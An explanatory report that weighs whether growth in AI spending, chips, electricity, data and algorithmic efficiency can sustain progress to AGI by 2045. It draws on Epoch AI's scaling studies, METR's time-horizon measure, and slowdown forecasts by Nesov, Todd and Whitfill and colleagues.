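# Could AI keep accelerating to AGI by 2045? The conditions on data, capital, energy and policy

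## What is being asked: AGI, the 2045 horizon and the inputs to AI progress

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Several of the largest AI companies have made it their goal. Progress toward it over the past fifteen years has depended on five inputs: money, computer chips, electricity, training data and research into better methods. Governments have helped in some places and hindered in others. The inputs have grown very quickly, and people disagree about whether they can keep growing long enough to produce AGI by 2045. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because "AGI" and "accelerating" each have more than one meaning.

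### What counts as AGI

From here on, AGI means a system that performs at human level across most cognitive tasks. Journalists often use a slightly stronger definition. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes AGI as the level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a blog post on AI forecasting, defines it as AI that could replace most workers, or at least most remote workers. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work".

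A system could meet the first of these and fail the others. Someone who does a job also has to decide which tasks need doing, remember what a client wanted last month and notice when the plan no longer makes sense, so a machine that does well on separate tasks may still do the whole job badly. OpenAI's wording is even more demanding if taken literally, because much valuable work is physical and would need capable robots. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, leaves robotics out of its forecasts.

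The choice of definition greatly affects the forecast date. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was decades earlier than the median date for full automation of every occupation, although the two questions sound nearly the same. Some forecasters now avoid the word AGI and name narrower milestones. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi distinguishes AI that can fully automate AI research from AI that can do every digital task, and complains that people arguing about "timelines" often mean different things.

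### What the best systems can do in late 2026

AI's record is very uneven. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checkable version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Genewein and colleagues list other feats from that year, including the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

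AI models have done less well at ordinary office work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gave six models tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two strongest models on Epoch's index, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers its own researchers' use of AI agents, meaning models that carry out multi-step work with software tools. The agents' estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate depended heavily on the kind of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

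People who judge AGI by hard cognitive tasks can conclude from this that it is close, but those who judge it by whether AI can replace staff will see that much is still missing.

### Why 2045

The year 2045 comes from the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he chose it as the date of the "singularity", a point at which machine intelligence vastly exceeds all human intelligence and change becomes too fast to follow. He expected human-level AI in 2029, so AGI in 2045 would be 16 years later than he predicted. Long-range planners have also used the year. For example, the British Ministry of Defence published a study of global trends "out to 2045" in 2014.

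The 2045 horizon is useful because nineteen years is enough time to build power stations and chip factories and to try several new approaches to AI. It is also enough time for any trend that multiplies yearly to reach a limit. A forecast for 2045 therefore has to include what happens when growth slows, while one for 2028 can simply extend the present trend.

### The three factors

Most forecasts start from compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running a model. Genewein and colleagues split its growth into parts that multiply together:

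growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar × growth in algorithmic efficiency

Spending on computing hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the past decade. Compute per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, as manufacturers have fitted more and faster circuits onto chips. The product of these two factors is 3.75, close to the fourfold yearly growth in the compute used for the largest training runs.

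The third factor, algorithmic efficiency, rises when researchers find a way to reach the same performance with less compute. For example, the compute needed to match AlexNet, a program that greatly advanced image recognition in 2012, has since fallen about threefold a year. A lab that needs a third of the operations for the same result gains as much as if it had three times the chips, which is why the combined quantity is called "effective" compute. Threefold is a cautious figure, and some estimates are sixfold or more.

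The product is 2.5 × 1.5 × 3 = 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten. They stress that each factor is uncertain and that the errors compound.

| Factor | Growth per year | Ten years at that rate | What could slow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on hardware | 2.5× | about 9,500× | Investors' willingness to pay; supply of chips and electricity; permits and export controls |
| Compute per dollar | 1.5× | about 58× | Physical and manufacturing limits on chips |
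| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | about 59,000× | Fewer good ideas left; too little compute for experiments |
| All three | 11.25× | about 32 billion× | Any of the above |

Electricity and policy mostly affect the first row. Buying more chips doesn't increase training while they wait in a warehouse for a grid connection. A government can speed up or refuse that connection, or stop the chips at the border. It could also restrict training directly, however cheap the hardware became.

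Data, by contrast, limits how much effective compute improves a model more than it limits the amount of effective compute. Researchers have fitted scaling laws, which predict how a model improves as its size, training data and compute grow. Under these laws, extra compute helps less if the supply of data stays fixed. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past a data shortage fairly smoothly by training models on data the models generate through practice in simulations and in the real world.

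On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, spending supplies 38% of the yearly growth in effective compute, cheaper compute 17% and better methods 45%. If spending stopped growing and the other two factors kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year. But a freeze in spending would probably slow progress on methods too, because researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which use compute. How much it would slow that progress is one of the main points in dispute.

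If spending grew 2.5-fold every year for the nineteen years until 2045, it would end up 36 million times higher than today, and no economy could pay for that. The present growth rate will therefore certainly end before 2045. The important questions are whether it ends before or after AGI, and what pace the remaining factors can sustain afterwards.

That later pace could still be considerable. Genewein and colleagues calculate that even someone sceptical about investment should expect the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year. A job that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. This calculation covers only abilities that AI already has. If a system cannot do a remote worker's job, many cheap copies of it cannot do the job either, unless their number makes up for what each copy lacks.

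### Growth and acceleration

People often call AI progress "accelerating" when they mean that it is exponential. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor every year. Elevenfold yearly growth is very fast, but its rate is constant. Acceleration in the stricter sense means that the growth rate rises.

A quantity that doubles every twelve months grows about a thousandfold in ten years. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before (12 months, then 10.8, then 9.7 and so on), the infinite series of doublings adds up to 120 months, so on paper the quantity reaches infinity within the same ten years. Mathematicians call this kind of growth hyperbolic, and the idea of a "singularity" comes from it. No physical quantity can complete the series. Genewein and colleagues note that frictions usually slow growth long before then, leaving an S-shaped curve.

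The cause usually proposed for acceleration is recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. A milder possibility is that progress shifts once from a slower steady rate to a faster one. Epoch AI found roughly that kind of shift in April 2024, when the best score on its capability index began rising nearly twice as fast. A single shift is weak evidence for a loop, since a new training method could produce the same shift and then stop yielding gains.

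Fast growth in compute need not mean fast growth in ability. If each further gain in ability takes ten times the effective compute of the last, tenfold yearly growth in compute yields only linear improvement. If ability rises in proportion to compute, it also grows exponentially. Genewein and colleagues think either outcome, or anything in between, is possible. Finding out requires measuring ability directly, and two measures dominate the debate.

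### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, rates a model by the length of task it can complete, where length means the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. Contractors with about five years' experience on average attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the chance of success on a task of human length *t*:

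P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) derives the horizon for any other success rate *p* as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1 and a sixteenth when β is 0.5, so a model with a long 50% horizon may be dependable only on much shorter tasks.

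The measured time horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. By then the test had few tasks hard enough for the best models. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 stretched from 5 to 66 hours, and it later labelled every measurement above 16 hours unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the test with much longer tasks on 20 November 2026. The best models now finish tasks of about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), who relays reporting by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. In January, METR (2026) estimated longer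 doubling times of 196.5 days over the whole record and 130.8 days for models released since 2023.

The trend is more certain than any single estimate on it. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January suite and estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, shows that difficulty for AI barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

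The larger worry is that most of the tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a computer, which is also the kind of work developers find easiest to train models on. METR's November update added tasks that call for judgement, and models did poorly on them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

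### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. The difficulty it addresses is that tests wear out. Early models all score zero on a hard test and recent ones all score near 100% on an easy one, so no single test can follow progress for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, link the tests through the models that have taken several of them. They give each model *m* a capability C and each benchmark *b* a difficulty D and a slope α, and choose the values that best fit the formula

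score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Their first version drew on 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 that month, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in November 2025. If the trend has held, the best score in December 2026 is about 168.

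Points on the index have no natural meaning. The index assumes that one number can capture a model's ability, an assumption Ho and colleagues call false. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that involved images. The difficulty of new and very hard tests is also mostly guesswork, because nearly every model fails them.

Still, the two measures agree quite well. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that among models with both scores, each doubling of the 80% time horizon has corresponded to a gain of about five ECI points. At 14 ECI points a year, the time horizon would double about every 130 days, almost exactly METR's January figure for recent models. But both measures rely on tasks with checkable answers, so they could be wrong in the same direction.

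Naam thinks benchmarks overstate the length of tasks that AI can complete in real work. Using figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI, he calculates that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizon inferred from benchmarks is 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure. Part of the gap arises because the two measures time different people, and an expert who knows the project may finish a task up to ten times faster than METR's contractors. If the 33-fold gap is nonetheless real and the horizon for work inside companies grows as fast as the benchmark one, it would take five doublings to reach the current benchmark level. That is a year and a half at the latest pace, or 2.7 years at METR's long-run pace. A forecaster who defines AGI by real jobs would have to add that much to a date based on the benchmark.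 Naam would add more, because in OpenAI's data from June to October the real-world horizon grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend.

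## The view that inputs can keep growing for long enough

Some forecasters expect more chips, electricity, data and research to be enough for AGI, and see no limit that must stop the supply from growing before then. They argue that these inputs can keep growing at roughly the present rate and that AI will keep improving as they do. Epoch AI has done the most detailed work on supply, and Genewein and colleagues have extended the argument to a decade. Neither group's work gives a date for AGI, which would also require a guess about how much compute AGI needs.

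### Four limits on training runs to 2030

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that a company could carry out by the end of the decade. It started from the compute used in the largest runs, which had grown about fourfold a year and had reached about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs). Six more years at that rate would multiply that by 4,096, to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

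The researchers then looked for anything that would make such a run impossible. For most of the limits, they projected the supply in 2030 from company plans, utility forecasts and past growth, subtracted what rival companies and other uses would take, and converted the rest into FLOP. They gave each uncertain input a range of values and linked inputs that tend to rise together, such as chip output and new power capacity.

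| Limit | How Epoch estimated it | Available to one developer by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, single campus | Announced projects and utilities' statements | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, many linked sites | Forecast growth of US data centres, less non-AI use | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | Growth in chip packaging and memory production | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
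| Data | Stock of text, images and video online | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Delays as chips exchange results | Does not apply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Power was the tightest limit. Meta had trained its Llama 3.1 model with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit of AI computing capacity. The chips, cooling and other equipment needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, developers to double efficiency again by calculating with shorter numbers, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, leaving the run at about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts.

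US data centres had a capacity of about 40 gigawatts, which Epoch expected to reach 90 by 2030. Non-AI computing would use 60 of the 90. If the best-supplied company held a third of the other 30 and put 80% of its share into one training run, it would have 8 gigawatts, which is enough for the run but leaves little to spare.

Chips were a looser constraint. The run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. The limits on production were packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and the manufacture of the memory itself. Epoch expected chip output to grow by 30% to 100% a year, enough, in its middle estimate, for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

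Epoch estimated the limit on data with two rules of thumb. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of one), and developers use compute most efficiently at about 20 tokens per parameter. The indexed web holds around 500 trillion tokens, enough for a model with 25 trillion parameters. Training that model would take about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP (6 × 25 trillion × 500 trillion), less than half the target. Epoch made up the shortfall with images and video. It left out synthetic data (data generated by models) because the evidence on it was mixed.

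Latency limits how quickly a model can be trained. A model's layers run one after another, and chips have to exchange results at each layer, so a larger model takes longer to process each batch of data no matter how many chips its developer owns. This becomes a serious obstacle only for training runs well above 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Epoch concluded that a run of that size would probably be feasible by 2030, though the low ends of the ranges for power, chips and data all fall short of it. The forecast covers only what companies could do if they spent hundreds of billions of dollars, and Epoch left open whether they would.

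### How the forecast looks in 2026

The forecast for chips has held up well. Epoch's model combined the growth in output with a 44% yearly gain in the speed of each chip, which implied that the computing power of new chips would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the actual figure at 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Data centres are also growing fast enough. The largest known one, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and the biggest sites are approaching a gigawatt of power. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, one site would hold 20 million H100-equivalents in early 2029. Meta plans to have 3.7 million at its Hyperion site by January 2028, which implies slower growth, but even that pace would reach 20 million in 2030.

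It is harder to say whether anyone has done a training run of the expected size. The fourfold trend implies about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 and 8 × 10²⁶ in 2026. xAI's Grok 4 exceeded the 2025 figure with about 5 × 10²⁶, but in July 2026 it was still the largest run known to Epoch AI. Companies rarely publish these numbers, but Anthropic gave a rough one in December 2026. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute. Vladimir Nesov noted in a comment on the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the statement doesn't rule out Anthropic's very largest models having used more.

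A shortage of hardware can't explain the low numbers. If Colossus 2 were as efficient as Meta's much smaller cluster, it could complete a run of 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 15 days. The 2026 milestone was therefore feasible, which is all Epoch had forecast. But at least one leading company advanced the frontier without reaching that milestone, so the size of the largest training run is a poorer guide to progress than it seemed in 2024.

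Epoch AI's estimate that a training run in 2030 would need 6 gigawatts assumed that the run would last three times as long as Llama's 72 days, which now looks doubtful. A model trained for that long may be out of date when it is finished, because a rival can start later with better chips and methods. Longer runs had accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch has since warned that an end to that trend could slow growth after 2027. If runs stay at about two months, the power needed in 2030 would be closer to 17 gigawatts, about twice Epoch's central estimate of what one company could obtain.

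### From more compute to more ability

The 2024 study dealt almost entirely with supply. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, also connects supply to what AI can do. It projects that if current trends continue, the largest models of 2030 will use about a thousand times the compute of the largest in 2025. One such training run would need hardware costing about $200 billion and draw around 10 gigawatts.

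Epoch AI gives three credible reasons the trend might break. Society might change how it coordinates AI development, for example if investors lose confidence or governments regulate tightly. Chips or electricity might run short. Or AI might automate much of AI research, in which case progress would probably speed up. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, which is a small example of coordination. A six-week delay would hardly be visible in a trend that runs for years, but repeated or compulsory delays would be.

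Epoch argues that the most useful ideas have been general methods for using more compute, in reply to researchers who sometimes object that ideas matter more than scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, was as large an innovation as any in the field, and training compute grew at about the same rate before and after it.

Epoch argues that once models start to make progress on a task, further scaling improves their performance fairly predictably. The relationship is loose across models from different developers. On GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, differences in training compute account for 45% of the variation in scores. The method also can't forecast progress on tasks where AI has made none yet. Epoch's example in 2025 was proving a substantive new theorem without help, which it thought plausible before 2030. A year later AI was producing major new mathematics.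 The results Genewein and colleagues list include a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in finite time. Epoch's baseline was, if anything, too cautious on this task. But the same limitation means the method could fail to identify an ability that scaling will never produce, and Epoch says its method cannot predict when AGI will arrive.

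Sceptics have also suggested that larger training runs are bringing diminishing returns. If so, the first sign should appear in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the prediction error of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Although the record covers only 13 models from one company, tested on that company's own code, and the faster decline has lasted less than a year, it is hard to reconcile with a stall in pretraining. OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For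 Common AI Safety Limits*.

### Ten years at ten times a year

Genewein and colleagues extend their estimate of tenfold yearly growth in effective compute past 2030. At that rate, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold in ten years. Developers could then run ten billion copies of an AI system for every copy they can run today, which is more copies than there are people alive. They could instead use the compute for much larger training runs, or to let each model work far longer on a problem.

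Their second argument is for readers who doubt that spending can keep rising. Cheaper hardware and more efficient methods alone would still cut the cost of a fixed piece of AI work about fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 after eight years (dividing by 4⁸, or 65,536) and about $954 after ten (dividing by 4¹⁰, or just over a million).

Fourfold a year looks modest compared with recent experience. Genewein and colleagues cite studies in which the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell 5-fold to 13-fold a year, although price competition explains part of that. CNAS, an American think tank, estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level would fall about a thousandfold in five years, which is also about fourfold a year.

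This matters for AGI because the first system to qualify might be very expensive to run. Suppose it needed $1 billion of compute to do one researcher's work for a year. It would have little practical use at first, but within ten years the same work would cost less than a laptop. The argument therefore supports a shorter gap between the first AGI and widespread use more than it supports the first AGI arriving at all. Genewein and colleagues also acknowledge that more advanced systems may need much more compute than today's, which would offset some of the savings.

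### What has to hold after 2030

Epoch's two studies stop in 2030, and ten years of growth from today would end in 2036. CNAS charted training compute out to 2042, with a separate curve that accounts for cost and hardware constraints, but nobody who holds this view has examined the 2030s in as much detail as Epoch examined the 2020s. Using the view to forecast to 2045 therefore requires several further assumptions.

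One limit is the share of the world's AI chips that a single training run can use. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, while total installed capacity has grown only 2.3-fold. This was possible because a leading run used just 2.5% of the world's AI chips in 2025. If that share keeps doubling each year, it will reach 100% in about 2031. Chips would run short before then, since companies also need them to serve customers. Epoch AI expects growth at the top labs to depend more directly on total chip production once they hold a much larger share of the world's compute. For training compute to keep growing at its old pace, manufacturers would have to expand about twice as fast as they do now.

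Growth in training compute also faces technical limits. If it passes 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 and keeps growing fourfold a year, training compute will enter Epoch's range for the latency limit in 2032 and exceed the top of that range in 2034. To go further, engineers would need to connect chips differently or find ways to train on larger batches. Epoch estimates that chips could in theory still improve at least 50-fold, enough to sustain improvement of 44% a year until about 2036.

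The assumption that spending can keep growing is the hardest to defend. The hardware cost of the largest clusters has risen 1.9-fold a year. If the largest cluster costs $200 billion in 2030, the same growth would bring the cost to $5 trillion in 2035 and over $60 trillion in 2039, roughly what all the world's workers now earn in a year. Epoch responds that AI able to replace most human labour could make the economy grow ten or more times faster, and such an economy could afford far more chips. But AI would have to be close to AGI before the most expensive clusters had to be paid for.

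The view can still hold without that boom if progress on a flat budget is enough. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year through 2030 and then, with spending frozen, fourfold a year. It would reach Genewein and colleagues' ten-billionfold mark in 2040 instead of 2036, still five years before 2045. Researchers would have to keep tripling the efficiency of their methods every year through the 2030s without any growth in their experiment budgets. Epoch, which is more confident than most about scaling, sees some evidence that new methods depend on growing compute.

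## The view that growth in inputs slows around 2030

Some forecasters accept most of the case for fast growth up to about 2030 but doubt that it will continue. They expect money, chips and researchers all to become harder to add at around the same time. If AI is good enough by then to generate the revenue for its own expansion, or to do much of the research, progress would continue. Otherwise, it would slow sharply, and AGI could be decades away. Benjamin Todd makes this argument in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article he updated in October 2026 for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. He expects it to become clear between 2028 and 2032 which outcome is happening.

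### AI spending and world output

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world's capital expenditure on AI, mostly chips and data centres, will approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, the long-run rate for computing hardware, it would reach about $6 trillion in 2028, $39 trillion in 2030 and $98 trillion in 2031. It would exceed world output in about five years.

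A lower growth rate wouldn't delay the slowdown much. The capital expenditure of the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, has grown by about 70% a year, and at that rate AI spending would pass world output in about 2035.

The leading labs have increased their computing power faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of the total. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of that year. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's stock tripled, they would use about 80% within five years. To keep quadrupling after that, they would need the world's AI spending to more than double every year, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically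 speeds up the economy.

### Longer waits for larger projects

Growth in inputs may slow well before anyone runs out of money. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that investors will spend in stages rather than commit trillions of dollars at once, because nobody knows what the returns will be. They expect investors to pay for perhaps ten times more compute, then see what the resulting products earn before deciding on the next step. In a February 2026 podcast quoted in *AI Capex Arms Race*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that if he bought enough compute for $1 trillion of revenue and earned only $800 billion, nothing could save him from bankruptcy.

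Each step also takes longer than the last. Edelman and Ho estimated the lead time between planning a project and deploying the resulting model at different levels of investment by one lab.

| Investment in compute | What the lab has to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
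| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

By one estimate, every tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year of delay, and these delays accumulate. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and its spending was growing 2.2-fold a year. On a simple projection, it would have a trillion dollars' worth in about 2030, but the added delays push that to about 2035.

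Edelman and Ho acknowledge that the added delay could be half as long as they estimate. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is normal. A sufficiently determined government could speed up other projects, and companies can apply for permits before they have the money.

Growth in OpenAI's spending on compute has so far sped up. Its president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. But its spending has only just reached the level at which chip makers have to upgrade their factories, and the longest waits begin at around $300 billion. A mild slowdown may be close, because OpenAI's forecast for its data centres implies that their power capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year through 2027, down from threefold.

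### How far growth could fall

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) works out what would happen if spending stopped rising altogether. Nesov compared the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with one that OpenAI's partners were building for 2026. The newer system was about 160 times as powerful, so power had grown 3.55-fold a year, and it cost $22–28 billion. On the same trend, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he found just about plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought nobody would pay without a transformative commercial success first.

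If spending levels off at $140 billion, compute can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Training systems would have become 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until 2050.

In the discussion under the post, Nesov moved that date to 2045. Technology companies will probably be richer by then, just as the largest companies 25 years after the dot-com bubble could afford projects three or four times as expensive, in real terms, as the biggest of 2000. He and a commenter agreed that growth would average about 1.55-fold a year from 2028 to 2045, though Nesov expected a crash in the early 2030s and then a recovery.

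Todd reaches almost the same figure by looking at chip supply. AI chips already use around half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. Once they use nearly all of it, supply can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories. Todd thinks chip output might then grow 20% a year. With chips also improving by 30% a year, computing power would grow by about 50% a year, and progress that used to take two years would take three to five.

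These estimates could be too high. Another commenter on Nesov's post pointed out that chips improve partly because chip companies spend more and more on research. If sales stopped growing, research budgets would too, and chips might improve much more slowly. Nesov replied that the cost of computing has fallen steadily for decades, although people could rarely predict what would keep it falling.

Nesov was also describing a scenario that he didn't particularly expect. It depended on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, only bringing out abilities the model already had. The results of 2026 count against that, at least in mathematics. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had essentially mastered the test by September 2026.

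### From slower compute to slower progress

How much would slower growth in compute slow AI itself? Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a small model to answer this. They measure ability by METR's 50% time horizon, Y. C is the compute that a lab uses for training, E is the compute its researchers use for experiments, and A is the efficiency of their methods. A × C is therefore effective compute. The model has two equations:

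Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first equation, the time horizon is some function F of effective compute. The second equation comes from the economics of research and gives how fast methods improve. A higher λ means extra experiments help more, and a higher β means each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of methods, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. Suppose methods improve so fast that the bottom of this fraction grows faster than the top. The fraction shrinks, and methods slow down. If they improve too slowly, the opposite happens. The growth rate therefore settles where top and bottom grow equally fast:

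growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

At recent rates of compute growth, most of this adjustment takes only months. If experiments stopped getting more compute, methods would keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year.

Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of a lab's research compute. This gives

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

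where γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more effective compute. Both the time horizon and research compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which under this model is possible only if γ was constant. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. (Growth rates here are logarithmic, so going from a doubling every year to a doubling every two years counts as half.)

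Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.454 and take λ/β to be about 0.95. With these values, ten times the training compute with the same methods would multiply the time horizon by 2.8. If experiments also got ten times the compute, the better methods they produced would raise the multiplier to almost eight.

The second equation leaves out researchers, human or artificial, so it rules out AI research that sustains itself without more compute. Adding human researchers changes the result little. With estimates for OpenAI, whose staff has grown 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

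### The test and the forecast

If γ is constant and the methods stay the same, time horizon plotted against training compute should form a straight line on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes that its developer trained in nearly the same way. The researchers inferred the time horizon for most of the 30 data points from other benchmarks.

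The fit gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level but used the same slope for all of them. That slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (an R² of 0.906). The line flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama models on the same amount of data, so the ratio of data to model size changed from one to the next. Adjusting for this raised R² to 0.949.

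The fit spans about four orders of magnitude in compute, but it is based on only two families of fairly small, old models. Some flattening remained after the adjustment, and a curve that allowed for diminishing returns fitted even better, with an R² of 0.972.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, one-month tasks would arrive seven years later than on that trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth has slowed. Diminishing returns would lengthen the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability from two years to seven.

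### What has happened to the trend since

AI can already do tasks that take a person a working week, or about 40 hours. If task length had kept doubling every seven months, as it did before, it would have grown from GPT-5's three hours in August 2025 to 40 hours only in late 2027. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports an earlier forecast of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with only a one-in-five chance of more than 40.

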